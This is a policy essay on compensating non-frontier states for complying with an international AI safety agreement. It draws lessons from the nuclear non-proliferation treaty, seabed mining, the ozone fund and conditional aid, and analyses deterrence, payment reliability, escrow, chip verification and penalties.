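The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered technology instead of money. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV promised them help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Almost every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

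This reward can help a country build what the treaty forbids. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it, but it showed that a promise of peaceful use could guarantee little.

Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear aid contributes to weapons programs. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Fuhrmann argued that civilian aid trains scientists and lowers the cost of a weapons program, making leaders more willing to start one.

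Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the danger to a much narrower group of transfers, such as bomb designs and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical aid and found that countries receiving help related to nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue weapons.

Nicholas Miller's findings in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) were more reassuring. He studied nuclear power programs instead of cooperation agreements, and found that countries with power programs were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power program gives a country more technical skill, but it also attracts foreign attention and makes the country depend on imported fuel and parts, leaving it with more to lose from sanctions.

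These findings are partly compatible, because a country can sign many agreements without building a power station. They also rest on few cases, since only ten countries are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons. Some of the correlation may arise because governments that already want a bomb have a reason to ask for civilian help. Kroenig's narrower result is easier to believe because the link between an enrichment plant and a bomb is direct. If it is right, a payer in an AI agreement can offer help with medical software fairly safely but should be much more careful about providing large numbers of chips.

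Little evidence suggests that suppliers shared peaceful nuclear technology mainly to reward restraint. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) found that they favored their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favored other democracies. The IAEA gives technical aid even to members that have not joined the treaty, such as Pakistan. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters gave India an exemption that let it buy civilian technology while keeping its weapons. A country that had given up its nuclear ambitions to get this technology could reasonably doubt that it had gained much.

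The reward could still matter when a supplier tied it to a particular decision. Canada insisted that South Korea join the treaty before buying a Canadian reactor, and South Korea ratified it in 1975. But South Korea also planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and gave up the purchase only under heavy American pressure.

The United States made North Korea a more direct offer in 1994, promising to arrange for two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. In exchange, North Korea would freeze its own reactors and related plants that could give it plutonium. Inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years. But the promised reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze had lasted at the sites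 inspectors could watch, and whoever pays states to join an AI agreement could expect no more than that from monitoring known data centers.

The treaty itself probably did restrain some states. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after trying to account for the fact that states with little interest in them were more likely to join. But members also had to consider alliances, inspections and possible sanctions, so this is not evidence that peaceful technology was the reason for their restraint.

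### Sharing the wealth of the seabed

The closest precedent for sharing future AI profits is the effort to share income from mining metals on the ocean floor. In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that an international agency manage the deep seabed for everyone's benefit. He estimated that by 1975 the agency could have an income of $6 billion a year, most of which would go to poor countries.

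The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. The Authority would also have its own mining company, and private companies would have to sell it their technology on fair terms. A private company could choose to pay the Authority 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. On sales of $500 million a year, it would owe $25 million a year at first and $60 million later. Divided equally among 150 developing countries, the higher sum would give each only $400,000 a year.

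The United States voted against the convention. President Reagan's administration objected to the forced sale of technology, the limits on production and the lack of a guaranteed American voice in the Authority's decisions. Few other industrial countries ratified it. Several passed their own mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims.

The United States lost very little by staying out of the Law of the Sea Convention, because it could use the parts it liked without accepting the part it disliked. In 1983, Reagan claimed an economic zone extending 200 nautical miles from the American coast, as the convention allowed, and said the country would follow the convention's rules on navigation. The United States treated these rules as customary law that applied to everyone.

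By the 1990s, metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked much further away. A 1994 agreement removed the forced sale of technology, the production limits and the fixed schedule of payments. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then accepted the convention. President Clinton sent it to the Senate, which has never voted on it.

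In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. He also asked for a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible, but did not commit the United States to sharing any. By then the International Seabed Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, so it had no mining revenue to share more than four decades after the Law of the Sea Convention was signed.

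The dispute shows that a promise to share future rents is not necessarily easier to get than a share of existing ones. Signing a Windfall Clause costs little while a payout looks unlikely, but in the seabed talks, everyone knew which countries had the ships and engineers to mine. The United States could see that its own companies would be paying, and it did not need to share what it could mine alone. Countries without the technology could withhold only their approval, and when they insisted on generous terms, the countries most likely to mine stayed out of the treaty.

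AI is in a similar position, because everyone knows where the leading companies are. But some AI rents already exist, especially in chip design, so governments don't have to negotiate over estimates as poor as Pardo's. Non-frontier states may also have more to withhold than the countries that wanted seabed revenue, if dangerous training becomes possible on their territory.

Industrial countries did accept one of the convention's rules on sharing. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles pays nothing for the first five years at a site. It pays 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, and the rate then rises by one percentage point a year to 7%. For a site producing $2 billion a year, the country would owe $20 million in the sixth year and $140 million a year from the twelfth. In return, coastal countries received recognized rights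 over a larger area, which they could not have secured as easily alone.

### Buying votes and buying reforms

There is good evidence that governments pay for diplomatic support. Ten seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries for two-year terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared the aid countries received on and off the council. A seat raised a country's aid from the United States by 59% and its aid from the UN by 8%.

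The typical developing country on the council got an extra $16 million a year from the United States, and about $45 million in years when the council faced especially important decisions. The extra aid began around the time a country won its seat and ended soon after it left the council. Poverty and trade ties don't change on that schedule, so the seat is the most likely explanation. The study measured aid rather than votes, so it cannot show how many governments changed their position for the money.

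A vote is easy to buy because it is quick and public, and it usually causes the government little trouble at home. When Yemen voted in 1990 against authorizing force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the United States knew immediately and soon cut its aid to Yemen. A signature on a safety agreement is easy to buy for the same reasons. Enforcement is harder to buy because customs officers have to open crates every week for years, and local companies may lose money.

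Loans for economic reform are a better guide to that kind of purchase. From the 1980s, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) offered many governments loans on condition that they cut subsidies, sold state companies or opened their markets. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied 220 of the World Bank's programs in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000). Domestic politics, such as whether the government had been elected and how long it had been in power, predicted most of the results. After accounting for those factors, Dollar and Svensson found that the number of conditions and the Bank's effort in preparing and supervising a loan made no difference.

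Lenders also kept paying when governments broke their promises. In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Svensson found no link between how well a country met its loan conditions and how much of the loan it received. Paul Collier gave the example of Kenya, which promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years in return for aid, and reversed it each time. Lenders' staff have a budget to spend, and a canceled loan can look like their own failure.

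Politics protects some borrowers even more. Randall Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) found that the IMF punished countries for shorter periods when they had influence with the United States, Britain or France. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland reported in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) that UN Security Council members got about 30% fewer conditions on their IMF loans. So the countries whose support is most valuable can most easily avoid doing what the lender asked.

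Suppose an AI safety agreement pays a government $150 million a year, and the government would save $60 million by neglecting inspections. If there is a 50% chance that others will notice, and the payer stops the money in only half of those cases, the government's expected loss is $37.5 million. That is less than it would save, so it would do better to neglect the inspections. If both chances were 80%, the expected loss would be $96 million, and the government would do better to comply.

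The ozone fund mostly avoided this problem because it paid for changes that tend to last. Once a factory has installed machinery for another chemical, going back to CFCs costs money. Some AI duties also involve lasting changes, such as fitting chips with permanent tracking devices, but most, including port inspections and checks on cloud customers, take the same effort every year.

### Five features of a successful bargain

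The ozone agreement had several advantages the other bargains lacked. The table compares all the bargains on five features and adds a judgment on AI safety.

| Feature | Ozone fund | Nuclear technology | Seabed revenue | Reform loans | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cost | Yes, for each factory | No | No | Partly | Only for importers |
| Cheap substitute | Yes, within a few years | Partly, for allies under US protection | Yes, mines on land | Rarely | For users, not for developers |
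| Easy verification | Mostly | At declared sites | Yes | For new laws, not their enforcement | For large training runs |
| Penalty for outsiders | Trade ban | Export controls, with exceptions | Almost none | Loss of the loan, often not enforced | Loss of chips, for now |
| Willing leader | United States | United States and Soviet Union | None | Lenders, but reluctant to punish | None yet |

AI safety clearly has only one of these features now, the penalty for outsiders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The penalty would weaken if China built its own supply chain and sold to outsiders, as China and India could have done with CFCs.

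Inspectors can measure computing power, but Scholefield and colleagues note that tests of a model's behavior cannot yet certify that it is safe. An inspector might confirm that a Gulf data center ran only approved models and still not know whether those models were dangerous. A secret training run also leaves no trace in the air, unlike CFC emissions, which scientists can measure from other countries.

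A hospital that only wants to use AI can buy a certified model as a cheap substitute, but a government that wants its own frontier developer has no equivalent. The ozone case offers some hope, because good substitutes for CFCs were not ready in 1987 either. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for them around 1980 and began again in 1986, when international limits looked likely. Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year when it redesigned its electronics production. A firm rule might likewise encourage companies to develop safer kinds of AI, but nobody knows whether these would be as useful as the systems they replaced.

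The costs are also much less certain than those of converting a refrigerator factory. An importing country can estimate its inspectors' salaries, but it can only guess the value of an AI industry it might have built.

The largest gap in the comparison with AI is the lack of a willing leader. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and benefit it by more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been well over $1 trillion. American chemical companies supported an international treaty because they expected strict rules at home anyway and could sell the substitutes abroad. The US government at first opposed the Multilateral Fund for fear of setting a precedent, but it stood to gain a great deal if China and India joined.

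Support in Washington has lasted through several changes of government. In 2020 Trump signed a law to reduce HFCs, and in 2022 the Senate approved the treaty's extension by a large majority (Rabe 2026). The Senate will therefore accept a treaty that includes payments to other countries when American industry gains from the treaty. The US government has not concluded from any comparable estimate that an AI agreement is worth far more than it costs, and US officials have spoken against global governance of AI.

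If that changed, the ozone model would fit importing countries best, because their costs are small and fairly easy to check. If eighty of them each spent $10 million a year on inspectors, customs work and incident reporting, a fund would need $800 million a year to cover it. That is almost five times the Multilateral Fund's average budget, but a tenth of the cost of offering each country $100 million.

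## Making the payer pay and the recipient comply

Port inspections have to continue every year, unlike the factory conversions that the ozone fund paid for. A government will keep inspecting and the payer will keep paying only while each expects the other to continue, so doubts about either one make both more likely to stop.

### What each side loses by cheating

The participation condition settles whether a state signs. Whether it keeps complying depends on what it would lose by breaking the rules. Suppose a state gains a net $50 million each year it stays in the agreement, and values a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain this year. If a breach ended its membership for good, it would give up

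50 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 50 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $450 million.

Its government would therefore turn down a developer that offered it $200 million to host a secret training run. But if the government sees a 20% chance each year that the payments will stop for good, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the future gains are worth about $129 million (50 × 0.72 ÷ 0.28). The government would then take the developer's money, even if the payer had never missed a payment.

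The table adds the possibility that inspectors don't notice the breach.

| Yearly chance that payments stop | Loss if inspectors are certain to notice | Expected loss if they have a 50% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $450 million | $225 million |
| 10% | $213 million | $107 million |
| 20% | $129 million | $64 million |
| 40% | $59 million | $29 million |

Even a 10% risk halves the deterrent. Elections in the recipient country have a similar effect. A government that has an even chance of being in office next year and cares only about its own time in power would use a factor of 0.45 and value its future gains at $41 million.

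The payer faces much the same choice. Suppose it pays the state $150 million at the end of each year and values that year's compliance at $200 million, so it also gains a net $50 million. If the payer skipped a payment and the state left, the payer would save $150 million but lose future gains worth $450 million. If it saw a 20% chance each year that the state would stop complying, however, those gains would be worth only $129 million, and it would do better to skip the payment. Skipping becomes the better choice when that yearly chance exceeds about one in six.

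Paying more can make up for distrust, but it is expensive. With a 20% yearly risk, the state would need a net gain of $175 million a year to have as much to lose as before. That would require raising the payment to $275 million, which is more than the state's compliance is worth to the payer. The payer would do much better to make the smaller payment more reliable.

### Can the United States promise money for years?

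An American president can promise payments but can't guarantee them. Even after a treaty wins the necessary two-thirds vote in the Senate, the Constitution requires Congress to pass a law before any money can be spent. Congress usually decides foreign spending one year at a time.

A change of government can stop promised payments, as happened with US contributions to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. President Obama pledged $3 billion in 2014 and had delivered $1 billion when he left office. President Trump stopped the payments. President Biden resumed them and made a new pledge, and in 2025 Trump canceled the $4 billion still outstanding.

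Money that Congress has already approved may not arrive either. In August 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not spend $4.9 billion of approved foreign aid, and a month later the Supreme Court let it withhold most of that money while a lawsuit continued. A 20% yearly chance that payments stop is therefore not an extreme assumption. At that rate, payments have a 41% chance of lasting four years.

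The United States has been more reliable when buying something of clear military value. It pays the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau under agreements that let it keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory. In 2024, Congress approved about $7.1 billion for the three countries over 20 years, using an ordinary law that didn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That averages roughly $120 million a year for each country, close to the payments in the examples here. But Palau signed an earlier funding agreement in 2010 and waited until 2018 for Congress to fund it in full.

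China's government could approve payments without opposition from a legislature, but no legislature or independent court would make it keep its promise to pay.

### Americans' claims on the same money

American politicians and companies are already discussing how to share AI wealth, and almost all their plans would pay Americans. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies give half their shares to a public fund. The bill covers companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It also has rules to stop them from avoiding the tax by moving their headquarters abroad.

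The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at then-current valuations and would pay out 5% a year, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. Since many AI companies pay small dividends or none, the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise that much.

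Paying forty countries $150 million each would cost $6 billion a year, which is less than 2% of the planned payout and about $18 per American. The fund could easily cover this, but a senator who voted for the foreign payments would have to explain why each voter's check was $18 smaller. Sanders justifies the fund by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity," but the bill would pay nothing to people outside the United States, who make up most of humanity.

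Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it and is unlikely to become law, according to Munis's *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (2026). Smaller versions of the idea have more powerful supporters. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, though its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." In July, OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares and wanted other AI companies to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A month earlier, Trump had said that public ownership "would be a beautiful thing," Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported.

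Public ownership could also make the government less willing to limit AI. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to restrict a model's release. If half of the companies' shares are worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion. A safety rule that lowered share prices by 10% would cost the government $70 billion, more than eleven times the yearly cost of paying the forty countries.

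### Promising before anyone has won

One way around these rival claims is to get the promise early, while nobody knows who will owe the money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models when competing companies would join such a pledge, building on an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that race, each company has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a company down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and seeing a rival do so is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much the companies mind losing to one another. If they know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

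s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader with a small advantage has to give up some safety to stay ahead. If its advantage Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Under the Windfall Clause, the winner gives part of its prize to good causes. This makes losing less bad, so the other companies take fewer risks to win and the leader can be more careful. If the companies value each dollar given away at 60 cents, a pledge of about 71% of the prize is enough for the leader to choose full safety and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 and its rival's from 0.20 to 0.57, because neither now faces a disaster.

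In Bova and colleagues' model, companies are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. But the model makes strong assumptions. Its players are companies, not states. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. A disaster hurts all the companies equally, and none can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The model also assumes that the winner pays what it promised, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and refuse to pay.

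They also conclude that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn how capable everyone is, but their formulas imply that a company that discovers it is far ahead may do better by withdrawing. Suppose everyone has pledged the whole prize and values a dollar given away at 60 cents. The leader's payoff is then 0.6, so a leader that could reach a safety level above 0.6 on its own would do better without the clause. In the paper's standard case, with two companies, e at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the leader would be in this position in about 72% of races. A smaller pledge would satisfy some of these leaders, but in 56% of races the leader could reach full safety on its own and would gain nothing from any pledge.

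The model therefore supports asking the United States and China for a promise while both still think they could lose the race. It is weaker evidence that the winner would keep the promise. It also leaves out the countries that aren't racing, which are the ones that would receive the shared profits.

### When one state is far ahead

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes how the prospect of one state pulling far ahead could prevent a deal years in advance. Advanced AI might give the leading state new weapons, enormous wealth and even protection from nuclear attack. Sanctions and a bad reputation would then do it little harm, so it could break nearly any promise. If other governments believe this could happen, they may refuse a deal today that would benefit both sides, even if that belief is wrong.

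However, a country that could break its promise to pay with little consequence might still keep it, because if AI had made it enormously rich, it would hardly notice a bill of $6 billion a year. The recipients would then depend on its goodwill, which is a poor basis for giving up a future industry but may be enough for inspecting ports. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. That is a serious problem for a deal between the United States and China, but the United States could pay Kenya without risking its own survival.

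AI might also make promises easier to enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that two countries could have "treaty bots" enforce an agreement, or that one country could use AI to make a commitment it cannot revoke. If such a system controlled the payments, a new president couldn't stop them. But the leading state would probably have built the system, and a small recipient would struggle to check that it had no hidden override. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such binding commitments can enable extortion and leave no way out when something goes wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the principles that AI systems follow, but notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behavior.

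A safety agreement that kept any state from getting so far ahead would be better protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if a short breach could win a decisive advantage, an agreement that only detects breaches would be unstable. Chips that blocked forbidden training would be safer. A recipient therefore has a financial reason to care about limits on the payer's AI development, because those limits keep the payer dependent on other countries.

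*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next one. With American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, the United States still needs other countries' help to control chips, so its promises are probably more believable now than they would be if its lead grew to several years.

### Escrow, trusts, advance payments and stages

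A payer can make its promise more reliable by putting money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it when both sides have met agreed conditions. In 1981, the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money after Iran freed 52 American hostages, though most of it went to cover Iran's debts to banks.

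Suppose the payer in the earlier example always keeps three years of payments in escrow. If the payer stops adding money, the state still gets three more years of payments as long as it complies. The state's future gains are worth about $216 million instead of $129 million, even though the payer is no more reliable. To fund this escrow for forty countries at $150 million a year each, Congress would have to approve $18 billion at the start.

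The holder of the money also has to withstand pressure from the payer. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States allowed $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, where Iran could use it to buy food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American and Qatari officials agreed to withhold the money from Iran for the time being. A country receiving AI payments would want the account held somewhere less dependent on the United States.

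An independent trust could hold shares in AI companies and pay recipients from the returns, so Congress would have to act only once. At a payout of 5% a year, the trust would need $3 billion in shares for each country, or $120 billion for forty. That is less than 2% of the fund Sanders has proposed. But American law would still govern the companies, and a later Congress could tax the trust's income heavily. Recipients would also lose money whenever a safety rule hurt AI companies' profits. The trust could avoid this by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments.

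Paying in advance moves the risk to the payer, since a government could take $150 million in January and stop inspecting ports in February. Smaller installments reduce the risk for both sides. If the payer sends $12.5 million each month, neither can gain much by cheating before the other notices. But monthly installments do little to deter a breach that brings in $200 million at once, because the deterrent there is the prospect of losing all future payments combined.

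The two sides could also start with small steps. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China might halt some frontier work without dismantling its program, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. A non-frontier state might pass a licensing law for the first payment, set up a chip registry for the second and admit inspectors for the third. It would learn whether the payer was reliable before giving up anything valuable. But some steps, such as turning away a data center, are hard to reverse. Escrow is most useful for these, because the payer can deposit the full compensation before the government acts.

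### What inspectors can check

The payer can withhold money only for breaches that someone can prove. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they had to very soon, given substantial political will and some help from the monitored countries. But some of a recipient's duties are much easier to check than others.

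| Duty | Available evidence | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip imports | Sellers' reports, customs data, random counts of chips | A few crates, or chips that local companies rent abroad |
| Supervise large data centers | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use, cameras, building plans | Training that many small sites share |
| License developers | The text of the law and the licenses issued | Officials who don't enforce it |
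| Prevent forbidden training | Records of chip use, limits on connections between chips | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Prevent dangerous research | Very little | Researchers with a new method that needs few chips |

Belfield estimates that a basic chip registry would need reports from as few as six companies, including NVIDIA, TSMC and Microsoft. Inspectors could then visit data centers and check for a random sample of the listed chips. If 200 of a country's 10,000 registered chips had been diverted, a check of 100 chips would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 20 had been diverted, the chance would be about 18%. Random checks therefore work well against the theft of enough chips for a large training run but not against small-scale smuggling.

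Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers' records can reveal them too, since data centers need many specialized parts besides AI chips. The paper also suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. But training spread across many small sites would be harder to find. If developers could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, checks that focus on AI chips would fail.

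Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are doing. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips, which makes large-scale training difficult but allows ordinary use of a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The country with the chips would lose the use of them even if they were doing nothing prohibited, so its government would probably want compensation.

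A payer could tie most of the money to the duties in the first two rows of the table. Paying much for a licensing law alone would be less wise, since a government can pass one quickly and never enforce it.

### Who stops the payments

Lenders have often kept paying governments that broke their promises, especially governments with powerful allies. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by making suspension automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a rule. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies couldn't protect it with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

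If the payer could trigger suspension alone, however, it could accuse a recipient whenever it wanted to save money. An AI agreement could separate the decisions:

1. Inspectors report a suspected breach, and the government has 30 days to explain or correct it.
2. If it does neither, a panel of experts from other countries decides whether a breach occurred and how serious it was.
3. After a finding against the government, the next payment goes into escrow unless two-thirds of the members object. The payer and the accused state don't vote.
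4. The government gets the money if it fixes the problem within a year. Otherwise, the money goes to members that complied.

The last step matters because a payer that got the money back would gain $150 million from each serious finding. The penalty should also fit the breach. A government might lose 5% of the year's payment for a late incident report and all of it for hiding a training run. Even then, the fund should keep paying inspectors and customs officers directly. If their work costs $60 million of the $150 million, the fund could hold back the other $90 million without making the ports less safe.

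A recipient also needs a way to complain about the payer. If the payer misses a payment, the recipient's obvious response is to stop inspecting, but this would endanger every other member. Releasing the money from escrow would be a safer remedy.

None of this would work if a powerful member could disable the panel. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The AI agreement could let panel members stay on until their successors took office, which would at least prevent one government from emptying the panel by blocking appointments.

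### Penalties in trade and chips

The loss of a payment may not deter a rich country or one with a generous rival offer. Several proposals therefore add penalties that don't depend on the payer's budget:

- The certification plan that Scholefield and colleagues describe, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, would restrict AI trade between certified and uncertified countries.
- Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* describes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would also share benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation," as *Sharing the AI Windfall* quotes it.
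- Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if inspectors found that it met safety standards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

These penalties also cost the countries that enforce them. If companies in certified countries bought $10 billion of AI products a year from an uncertified one, and replacements cost 5% more, enforcement would cost those companies $500 million a year. *Chips for Peace* also requires members to share benefits, so, as with profit sharing, the payer might not pay.

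Refusing to sell chips to a country costs NVIDIA little when chips are scarce, because someone else will buy them, but it costs a lot in a glut. At the latest pace, a country that buys 1% of NVIDIA's output brings in about $4.6 billion a year in sales and roughly $3 billion in operating income. The penalty would therefore be least credible after a fall in demand, when NVIDIA would lobby hardest against it and the AI profits available to share would also be low.

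Third countries offer a way around all three penalties. A developer in an uncertified country could sell through a subsidiary in a certified one, and customers might never learn where it had trained the model. Enforcers would have to trace the model, which is harder than tracing a shipment. Smugglers can buy chips through companies in a member country, and a banned company can rent computing power there without moving any chips. Belfield suggests sending a chip a coded message and timing the reply, which will take longer if the chip is farther away than its owner claims. This would detect a smuggled chip but not a remote customer, so members would still need to check who was renting their computers.

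Members might also use safety penalties to make money. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* notes that in 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Washington had restricted these chips on national security grounds. A government in Africa or the Gulf could reasonably suspect that its access would depend on what it paid or bought, regardless of its safety record.

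The companies that would benefit are helping to design such schemes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries that "participate and follow the rules," according to Outlook Business's *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. The forum might improve safety, but it could also steer its members toward American suppliers. If the US government owned part of those suppliers, it would profit from the rules it enforced.

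An independent body could use published safety standards to decide which countries qualify. The United States would then have to let NVIDIA sell to a country that met the standards but refused to buy American models, and stop the company from selling to a profitable customer that failed them.
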